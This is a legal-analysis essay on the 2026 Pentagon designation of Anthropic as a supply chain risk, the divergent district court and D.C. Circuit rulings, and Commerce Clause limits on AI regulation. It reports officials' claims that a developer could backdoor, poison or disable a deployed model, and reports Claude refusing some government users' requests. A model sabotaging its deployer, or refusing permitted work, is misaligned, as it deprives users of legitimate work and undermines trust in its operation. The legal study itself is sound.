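In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Officials thought a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It agreed to drop most other restrictions but kept those two.

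On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

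The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic could challenge the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in a federal district court. Challenges under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, so two courts judged largely the same events.

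### The record in San Francisco

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had himself been negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael dated the memo Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday 3 March.

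Michael wrote that Claude was a black box controlled by a "hostile party", that it might contain backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk had risen in stages as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for what he called an approval role in operations, became increasingly hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation.

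The record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. By the company's undisputed account, a deployed model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote about the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version, and they wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

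Lin also compared the stated fear with how officials had behaved. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. It had documented no supply chain concern before the dispute. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

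The email is much stronger evidence than the clearance, which officials granted before the argument about terms and before the operation that Michael mentioned. An official who believed that a supplier might secretly sabotage his weapons would hardly be finishing a contract with it the next morning. But Michael might have believed that the danger lay in the supplier's refusal to accept the term, and that a signature would remove it. His memo mixed the two ideas.

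#### The wording of section 3252

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She thought that if a supplier could become an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the definition would have no limits. The government asked for deference to its predictions, but she replied that even the greatest deference required some articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

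#### The duty to consider less intrusive measures

Before using section 3252, the Secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why he rejected them. Hegseth's determination repeated the statute's phrase. He sent the committees six identical letters, none of which discussed any alternative, and Lin inferred that he had never compared the options.

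The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the government switch to another supplier. Government lawyers said that ending the contract would not stop Anthropic from returning as another firm's subcontractor. That is a sensible concern, but Michael had not raised it in the memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms.

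The duty to record which lesser measures officials rejected helps a reviewing judge, who can check the file for that comparison without deciding how dangerous the supplier is. ECRA tells officials to use controls only to the extent necessary, but it does not require them to record the lesser measures they rejected when they send licence letters.

#### Pretext and retaliation

Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and that the reasons appeared pretextual, relying on the census case. The government answered that an official may begin with a preference, and cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), which concerned the ending of an immigration policy. Lin observed that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied, whereas officials here had taken two business days. She admitted Michael's email, which was not in the administrative record, under an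 exception for evidence of bad faith, but said she would have reached the same result without it.

Lin's First Amendment ruling used a different test. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motivating factor. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them, not just that it could have. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's posts, which attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and on Michael's complaint about the press. The government argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk.

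The judge set aside the designation and Hegseth's order and granted an injunction. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Her preliminary injunction in March had already blocked the measures. The government had appealed it, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

### What the D.C. Circuit accepted

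After Lin's ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

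Katsas found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a risk of the kind the statute covers. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

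The California record contains incidents of both kinds, but Lin gave them little weight. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive questioned the operation in a conversation with a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

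#### The meaning of "manipulate"

FASCSA defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts. The majority held that a company manipulates its product when it deliberately trains it to refuse tasks, and therefore called manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty", according to RedState's quotation from the opinion. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the definition depended on what Anthropic does, not why.

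This reading has some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb, which would be odd if every verb already implied malice, and people can extract data for innocent reasons. But its breadth is a problem, because every manufacturer designs its product to control how the product works. The National Law Review points out that a software company could now count as a risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who do not pay.

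Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. Because "otherwise manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

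The Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If the majority is right about the definition, these findings are the real limits on the power, so it matters how strictly a court reviews them.

#### A clean break

The majority did not check the finding on alternatives very strictly. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the Pentagon could decline to buy the model, which would spare the company a damaging label. Katsas answered that an ordinary contract termination over the same concerns would have been just as stigmatising, and noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. He accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty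 of reviewing Claude's use system by system.

That reasoning would satisfy the requirement in almost any case, because total exclusion is nearly always simpler than sorting the risky uses from the harmless ones. An official who is allowed to cite the difficulty of sorting will rarely have to do it. The Pentagon, for instance, could have sorted Claude's uses by removing it from combat systems and keeping it for office work.

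The majority's concern about reliability was more substantial. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Lin had relied on the Pentagon's testing of each model, but testing can miss rare refusals. If a model refuses one request in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a refusal. But every developer trains its models to refuse some things, so testing has this limit for all of their models, and Anthropic differed from the other developers in that it would not sign.

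### Why the results differ

Most of the difference on the designation itself comes from the wording of the two statutes. Huamani reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion, because "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 suggest hostile intent, while "any person" and "manipulate" in FASCSA do not. The wording also determined what evidence the Pentagon needed. It had almost nothing to show the danger of secret sabotage that section 3252 requires, but it could meet the FASCSA definition with little more than Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude.

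The constitutional claims are another matter, because they do not depend on either statute's definition.

| Issue | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because its restrictions were open | Yes, because it builds restrictions into Claude | Wording |
| Did officials deal properly with lesser measures? | No, they discussed none | Yes, a clean break was reasonable | How closely each court looked |
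| Did they punish speech? | Yes | No, the reason was a contract term | Reading of the events, and which orders were under review |
| Was notice afterwards enough? | No, nothing was urgent | Yes, the Pentagon had to act quickly | Reading of the events |

Both courts drew inferences from the Pentagon's continued dealings with Anthropic. Katsas noted that officials had pursued the relationship even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI, and he took this as a sign that its views had not bothered them. Lin thought that officials who kept negotiating could not really have feared sabotage, and that they would quietly have made a deal once they had punished the company in public. These inferences are compatible, since officials might have had no objection to Anthropic's opinions and no fear of sabotage.

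The ultimatum of 24 February is hard to fit into Lin's account of retaliation. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he made it depend on whether the company accepted a contract term. Lin gave weight to the punishment coming the day after Amodei's statement, but by then the deadline had arrived. She also concluded that accepting the term would not have saved the company, because the government's brief said the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights. Hegseth had implied that accepting it would. That contradiction suggests that lawyers developed the sabotage theory later, which supports her finding of pretext more than her finding about speech.

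However, Lin was judging Trump's and Hegseth's orders as well as the designation. Trump's order applied to agencies with no military role, such as the federal housing finance regulator, and Hegseth's order to contractors covered their non-military business, which the government conceded he had no statutory authority to do. Operational risk does not explain either order, and neither was before the D.C. Circuit, whose ruling leaves other agencies free to use Claude. So the Pentagon may well have removed Claude from its own systems because of the contract term, while the wider orders were meant to make an example of a critic.

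Officials may also have wanted to force Anthropic to sign. Hegseth's threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, as the alternative to banning the company, fits that explanation well. Using a sabotage law as a bargaining tool would make the stated reason contrived, even if it punished nobody's speech. Under the census case, courts ask only whether the stated reason is genuine. Lin's ruling on pretext could therefore survive on appeal even if her ruling on retaliation did not.

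### Notice before or after

The due process rulings conflict, and the D.C. Circuit's is also hard to reconcile with its decision for Hesai five weeks earlier. That decision required notice and a chance to reply before a listing unless officials had a particular reason for haste. Lin quoted it nine days after it came out and saw no principled difference between calling a company a Chinese military company and calling it a supply chain risk. Anthropic had learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing, and could easily have corrected the mistake about backdoors.

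FASCSA normally requires notice before an exclusion, but an agency head may delay the notice if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Hegseth had made that finding, and the D.C. Circuit held that it was enough for the Pentagon to promptly tell Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons and then let it respond. The Pentagon had shown no comparable urgency about Hesai.

The claimed urgency is also doubtful. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic stressed early in the case that officials were banning the product while requiring the company to keep supplying it. An official can reasonably stop new installations at once and still need months to replace old ones. But Hegseth had threatened the designation at a meeting three days before he ordered it, and he could have handed over the evidence then.

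How much a company loses without notice depends on which reason the court treats as the real one. The best defence of the D.C. Circuit's result is that earlier notice would have changed little. The majority upheld the exclusion because Anthropic builds in restrictions and would not accept the Pentagon's term, and Anthropic already knew both facts. Lin examined a technical risk, which Anthropic could have rebutted in a short response if it had been given notice.

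### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

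*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief opposing a rehearing and used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI to support its argument. The government also opposed the rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to defend, because the ruling seems to cover any supplier who can restrict its own product. Two days later, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since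 2018.

### Operational judgments and penalties

Just Security published its proposal before either final ruling. Under the proposal, courts would defer heavily to officials' operational judgments, such as which software to run in a weapons system. When officials use a security power to impose a penalty, courts would ask whether the penalty fits the risk the statute addresses and whether the record supports or contradicts the stated reason.

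The proposal works well at the extremes of the Anthropic case, where removing Claude from military systems is an operational judgment and ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic is a penalty. It works less well for the measure the D.C. Circuit upheld, which bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Just Security would count a designation that puts pressure on third parties as a penalty. But if the Pentagon may refuse to run Claude on its own computers, it is hard to see why it must accept Claude on a contractor's computers for the same job. The "supply chain risk" label hurts Anthropic whether the measure is operational or punitive, so deciding which it is first requires a view about why officials took it.

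Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A broader objection is that judges cannot assess motives in security matters at all. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court warned judges against second-guessing security clearances. Justice Thomas, dissenting in the census case, predicted that opponents would accuse every administration of bad faith. The D.C. Circuit raised a similar concern in April when it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting one company's financial losses with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

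The objection is strong when the question is whether a danger is serious enough. But Lin's strongest points required no military knowledge. Anybody can see that a memo is dated after the order it supports, that an under secretary's sworn account changed within a week, or that he was trying to close a contract with a supposed saboteur. Courts have also resisted the flood of accusations that Thomas feared. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an executive order on federal unions despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points, because the order itself had a legitimate security basis.

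A more serious weakness of pretext review is that it rewards officials for keeping their motives quiet. Lin had so much evidence because Trump and Hegseth announced their anger online before anybody had written the analysis. If Hegseth had said nothing, waited six weeks and commissioned a longer memo from the right under secretary, she would have had far less evidence, even if his motives had been the same. A finding can therefore survive this kind of review without being sincere.

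Pretext review would constrain export controls on AI even less. The rule against contrived reasons in the census case rests on the APA, from which ECRA exempts BIS, so a company that thought a BIS letter was punitive would probably have to argue that officials had retaliated against its speech. The remark about Anthropic's "recklessness" after the June directive was a criticism of the company's conduct, not its opinions, so it would not have helped such a claim much. A bargaining motive would be even harder to challenge, because it doesn't involve speech.

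Such a company might also never see the evidence. The Pentagon had to compile an administrative record, and it filed all of it on Lin's public docket. Without an APA claim, BIS would ordinarily have no such record to produce, so a judge would have to order officials to hand over their documents before anyone could compare the dates.

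## Findings about effects on commerce

Motive matters much less when Congress uses its power over commerce. The Supreme Court upheld the 1964 law that barred hotels from turning away Black travellers, even though Congress was mainly concerned with discrimination rather than commerce. Congress can use this power for almost any aim, including AI safety, as long as it regulates commerce or something that substantially affects commerce.

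Many AI controls need no finding about effects on commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States", and shipping a chip from California to Malaysia is foreign commerce whatever its economic effect. Congress has to show an effect on commerce only when it regulates something other than trade across a border, such as keeping a file on a laptop.

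### Guns, violence and marijuana

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995), Chief Justice Rehnquist listed three powers Congress has over commerce within the country. It may regulate how people use the channels of interstate commerce, protect the people and things that move through them, and regulate activities that "substantially affect" interstate commerce. Only the third power depends on evidence of an economic effect.

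Alfonso Lopez, a senior at a San Antonio high school, carried a handgun and five bullets to school. Federal prosecutors charged him under a 1990 law banning guns in school zones. The government admitted that Congress had made no findings about commerce when it passed the law, so its lawyers had to connect guns in schools to commerce themselves. They argued that guns in schools lead to violence, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that pupils who learn less become less productive workers. Five justices rejected this argument because it would let Congress regulate almost anything, including what local schools teach.

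The Court did not require findings, but said they could help judges when the effect on commerce was not "visible to the naked eye". The government pointed to what Congress had learned from earlier gun laws, but the Court refused to rely on those findings because they dealt with other subjects. Likewise, a drafter could not count on old findings about chip exports to support a new law about model weights.

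Five years later, in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the part of a 1994 law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue for damages. Christy Brzonkala, a student, had used it to sue two Virginia Tech football players who she said had raped her. The Court ruled this way even though Congress had made many findings that such violence affects commerce: it deters people from travelling and taking jobs across state lines, lowers productivity and raises medical costs. Rehnquist, again writing for five justices, replied that if the total economic effect were enough, Congress could regulate murder too. More evidence would not have helped, because judges decide for themselves whether an effect is close enough to commerce. These judges did not regard violence as an economic activity and would not add up its distant effects.

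In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the federal government without requiring specific findings from Congress. Angel Raich and Diane Monson used home-grown marijuana on their doctors' advice, as California allowed. After federal agents destroyed Monson's plants, the women argued that Congress had never found that home-grown medical marijuana affected the interstate market.

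In Gonzales v. Raich, six justices ruled against two patients who used locally grown medical marijuana. Justice Stevens, writing for five of the six, said that judges need only ask whether Congress had a "rational basis" for believing that the activity, taken as a whole, substantially affects interstate commerce. He found that it did, because marijuana has a large interstate market, agents cannot easily tell local plants from others, and home-grown supplies can leak into that market. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought the majority's definition of economic activity would cover nearly everything productive that people do.

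After these cases, the evidence Congress needs depends mostly on whether a court calls the activity economic. A plausible theory of its effect on commerce will usually be enough for economic activity, but even an extensive record may not be enough for other activity. Stevens noted an exception for special concerns such as free speech, where courts may expect specific findings even when Congress clearly has power over the activity.

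### Selling, training and possessing

Congress can directly regulate the sale of API access across state lines, including for safety reasons, without making findings about the economy. For example, a customer in Texas might pay a company in California for answers from a data centre in Virginia. Congress could probably also regulate a company that sold only to customers in its own state, because the company would be competing in a national market. But if a court treated a model's answers as speech, Congress would need evidence of the harm the law was meant to prevent.

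Training a model in one state for internal use is harder to connect to interstate commerce. Suppose a drug company in Ohio trains a large model on its own chips, only its own scientists use it, and nobody pays for access. The closest precedent is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which both *Lopez* and *Raich* discuss. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a quota of 11.1 acres of wheat but sowed 23, intending to use the extra on his farm. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty for exceeding the quota because farmers who grow their own wheat buy less of it, and together they affect the price. Likewise, the drug company would otherwise have bought a subscription from a developer.

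Training also looks economic because of its cost. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $140 million, and the company would have bought the chips from another state or country. Different companies' private models are not interchangeable in the way that wheat is, as a challenger could point out, but this probably would not matter because the models still compete for the same work.

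Congress would be legally safest if it regulated in-house training as part of a wider scheme. If it licensed the sale of powerful models but exempted models kept in-house, a developer could do the riskiest work without a licence, and thieves could steal a copy. The Court reasoned similarly in *Raich*, accepting that an exemption for home-grown marijuana would leave a "gaping hole" in federal drug law.

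Congress should avoid a finding that somebody may misuse the model, that misuse is costly, and that the cost reduces national output. Safety advocates would most naturally write this finding, but the same argument failed in *Morrison*. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, because Congress may protect the instrumentalities of interstate commerce even when the threat is local. *Lopez* gives the destruction of an aircraft as an example. A finding that a model can help people shut down an interstate pipeline or a payment network fits that power quite well. A finding that it can help them make a poison would have to rely on deaths and lost work, unless Congress tied it to commerce in some other way.

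Possessing weights is the hardest of the three activities for Congress to regulate under the Commerce Clause. A student might copy a model from a friend's memory stick and never pay or earn anything from it. Massey (2025) points out in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that using open-source software requires no transaction, so AI software can escape controls on investment. Without a transaction, possession also looks more like the gun possession in *Lopez* than the wheat growing in *Filburn*. A short criminal law that only banned possessing dangerous weights would be in serious constitutional trouble, and detailed findings about the danger would not save it.

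The result could be different if the ban belonged to a comprehensive system of licences for developing, selling and hosting models. Weights resemble marijuana in that investigators could not tell a local copy from a download, since copies are identical, and one copy can spread to anybody. But marijuana had a lucrative interstate market, while many models are free to download, so the government would have to rely on the market for products built on them.

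### A clause that does the work of a finding

Congress can avoid much of this doubt with a jurisdictional element, a clause that limits a law to cases with a specific connection to commerce. A prosecutor then has to prove the connection each time, and Congress doesn't have to show that the activity affects the economy as a whole.

In 1994, while *Lopez* was under way, Congress added findings about guns, schools and commerce to the law at issue, but the government did not rely on them to make up for the original lack of findings. After the government lost, Congress passed the ban again in 1996, limiting it to guns that have moved in, or otherwise affect, interstate or foreign commerce. Appeals courts have upheld that version. Prosecutors rarely have difficulty proving the link to commerce, because the Supreme Court held in 1977, in a case about another gun law, that it is enough if the gun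 once crossed a state line.

A law on weights could cover anyone who possesses a listed model "that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce". Download records would usually prove that movement. The student's copy is a harder case, because the friend made it in Ohio, even if the original download came from Virginia. Congress faced a similar problem with child pornography and extended the law to images produced using materials from interstate commerce. A law on weights could likewise cover any model trained on chips that had crossed a state or national border. Almost all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so this would cover nearly every powerful model.

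Such a clause can be criticised for excluding almost nothing. In 2011 Justice Thomas objected when the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about a ban on felons owning body armour that had been sold in interstate commerce. He noted that government lawyers had conceded that, on their theory, Congress could ban the possession of french fries. If a majority came to share his concern, the Court might strike down a law that relied only on the clause, so adding a short finding about the market for models would be prudent.

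The clause also settles only whether Congress has the power to act. Proof that a file came from a server in Virginia, for example, does not show whether the file is dangerous.

### The limit on states

Unlike Congress, states have a general power to protect their residents, and they need no finding about commerce to use it. But courts have long read the commerce clause as also restricting state laws that interfere with interstate trade, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. It mainly targets protectionism, meaning laws that favour local businesses over competitors from other states.

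Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its supposed local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although the grower could pack them more cheaply at its existing plant in California.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges much harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. They argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice control business outside its borders. *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) reports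 that all nine justices rejected an "almost per se" rule against such laws.

On *Pike*, six justices thought that courts could weigh economic costs against noneconomic benefits, and five thought that the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The farmers still lost because only four justices held both views. Justice Barrett saw a substantial burden but thought that no judge could weigh it against the moral interests behind the law. A company challenging a state AI safety law would face the same difficulty, because a court would have to compare compliance costs with a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

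### What California and New York wrote

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators praised the state's lead in AI and the benefits they expect from it. They were concerned that advanced systems built without proper care could enable hacking and biological attacks or escape human control. They also found that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers report enough to protect the public.

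The finding about voluntary frameworks would probably help California most under *Pike*. If the largest companies already do most of what the law requires, the law must add little burden on commerce. A challenger could reply that it must also add little benefit, but would still have to show that the burden is clearly excessive, which a small burden rarely is.

The findings are weakest at the last step, because there is little evidence that publishing a framework makes a catastrophe less likely. That may not matter under *Pike*, where a court considers the benefits a law is supposed to have. It would matter more if a developer argued that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* predicted that the federal government would challenge SB 53 on First Amendment grounds.

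New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That clause resembles a jurisdictional element in a federal statute. It will exclude few major models, because nearly every large developer has users in New York, but it helps the state argue that it is regulating activity within its own borders.

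The two laws also show what a "patchwork" of state rules can mean in practice. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident and New York allows 72 hours. A company that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It has to file two reports and track two definitions, which costs money, but neither state requires anything the other forbids.

### The federal case against state AI laws

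On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up by memo on 9 January 2026. According to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, one of its grounds for these challenges is that state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce".

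The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify such laws by 11 March in a report that S&P Global (2026) described as a road map for the Task Force. None of this cancels a state law, but the order set in motion lawsuits, agency guidance and funding conditions that might affect such laws later (Baker Botts, *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, 2026).

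Trump claimed that differing state rules raise compliance costs, particularly for start-ups, and hold back innovation more than a single light national standard would. He gave no estimate of those costs. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares this with the regulation of airlines and car emissions, where Congress itself chose national rules over state ones. Congress can replace differing state rules without proving that they are excessively costly, but the Justice Department has to prove this when it sues under *Pike*.

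The argument about start-ups also fits some laws much better than others. Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on companies that merely used AI for decisions about matters such as jobs and health care, and many of those companies are small. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) argues that the order relies on an outdated picture of the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal judge struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. Companies can now check users' locations and switch features on or off by state. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a First Amendment case, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification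 law and recognised how much the internet had changed. The essay concludes that a challenger needs concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible or excessively costly.

That argument is strong for rules about what a chatbot shows its users but weaker for rules that affect training, because a developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. In its suit against Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI said it might have to redesign, retrain or constrain its Grok model, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Constraining the answers Coloradans see would be far cheaper than retraining the model, so a court would want to know which of the three the law required.

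Separating users can also be harder than the essay suggests, as Anthropic found in June when it had to shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone. But a user's state is much easier to detect than a user's nationality, so the episode only modestly supports a company's claim that it cannot comply with one state's law.

The Justice Department has not yet tested its commerce argument in court. xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act in April, claiming among other things that the law regulated conduct elsewhere and failed the *Pike* test. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the department asked to join the case on 24 April. Its own complaint relied on equal protection, arguing that the law required and authorised discrimination by race and sex. Colorado's governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband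 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department supported xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims in that suit. The judge refused an injunction on 4 September. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* attributes the refusal to xAI's three-month delay, its failure to show irreparable harm and the strong public interest in the law.

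Challengers have had some success with speech claims. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its election deepfake law against a former legislator and his political group, but left the law in force for everyone else.

| State law | Grounds of the challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|
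| California, disclosure of training data | Speech and trade secrets | Judge refused an injunction, and xAI appealed |
| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | Speech, commerce, vagueness and equal protection (xAI); equal protection (Justice Department) | State replaced the law before any ruling |
| Minnesota, ban on fake nude images | Speech | Judge refused an injunction, and xAI appealed |
| Montana, election deepfakes | Speech | Injunction protects only the plaintiffs |

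No court seems to have ruled on a commerce challenge to a state AI law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed another argument against such laws, suggesting that existing federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. That theory depends on what Congress has enacted, so figures on compliance costs would do little to support it.

Congress could end the argument by passing its own law. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Congress could easily justify either version under the commerce clause, because companies develop frontier models for sale across the country.

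### When economic harm counts as a security threat

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 leaves little distinction between commerce findings and security findings. It lets a president restrict imports after the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten to impair national security. Both officials must recognise "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation to our national security" and consider unemployment, lost skills and lost investment from excessive imports. An official can therefore base a security finding mainly on trade and employment figures.

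In 2018 President Trump used section 232 to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. His Defense Secretary, James Mattis, had written that the military needed only about 3 per cent of American production of each metal, and that imports did not stop his department from getting what it needed. Those points would badly undermine a finding about military supply, but they did much less to undermine one about the health of the industry.

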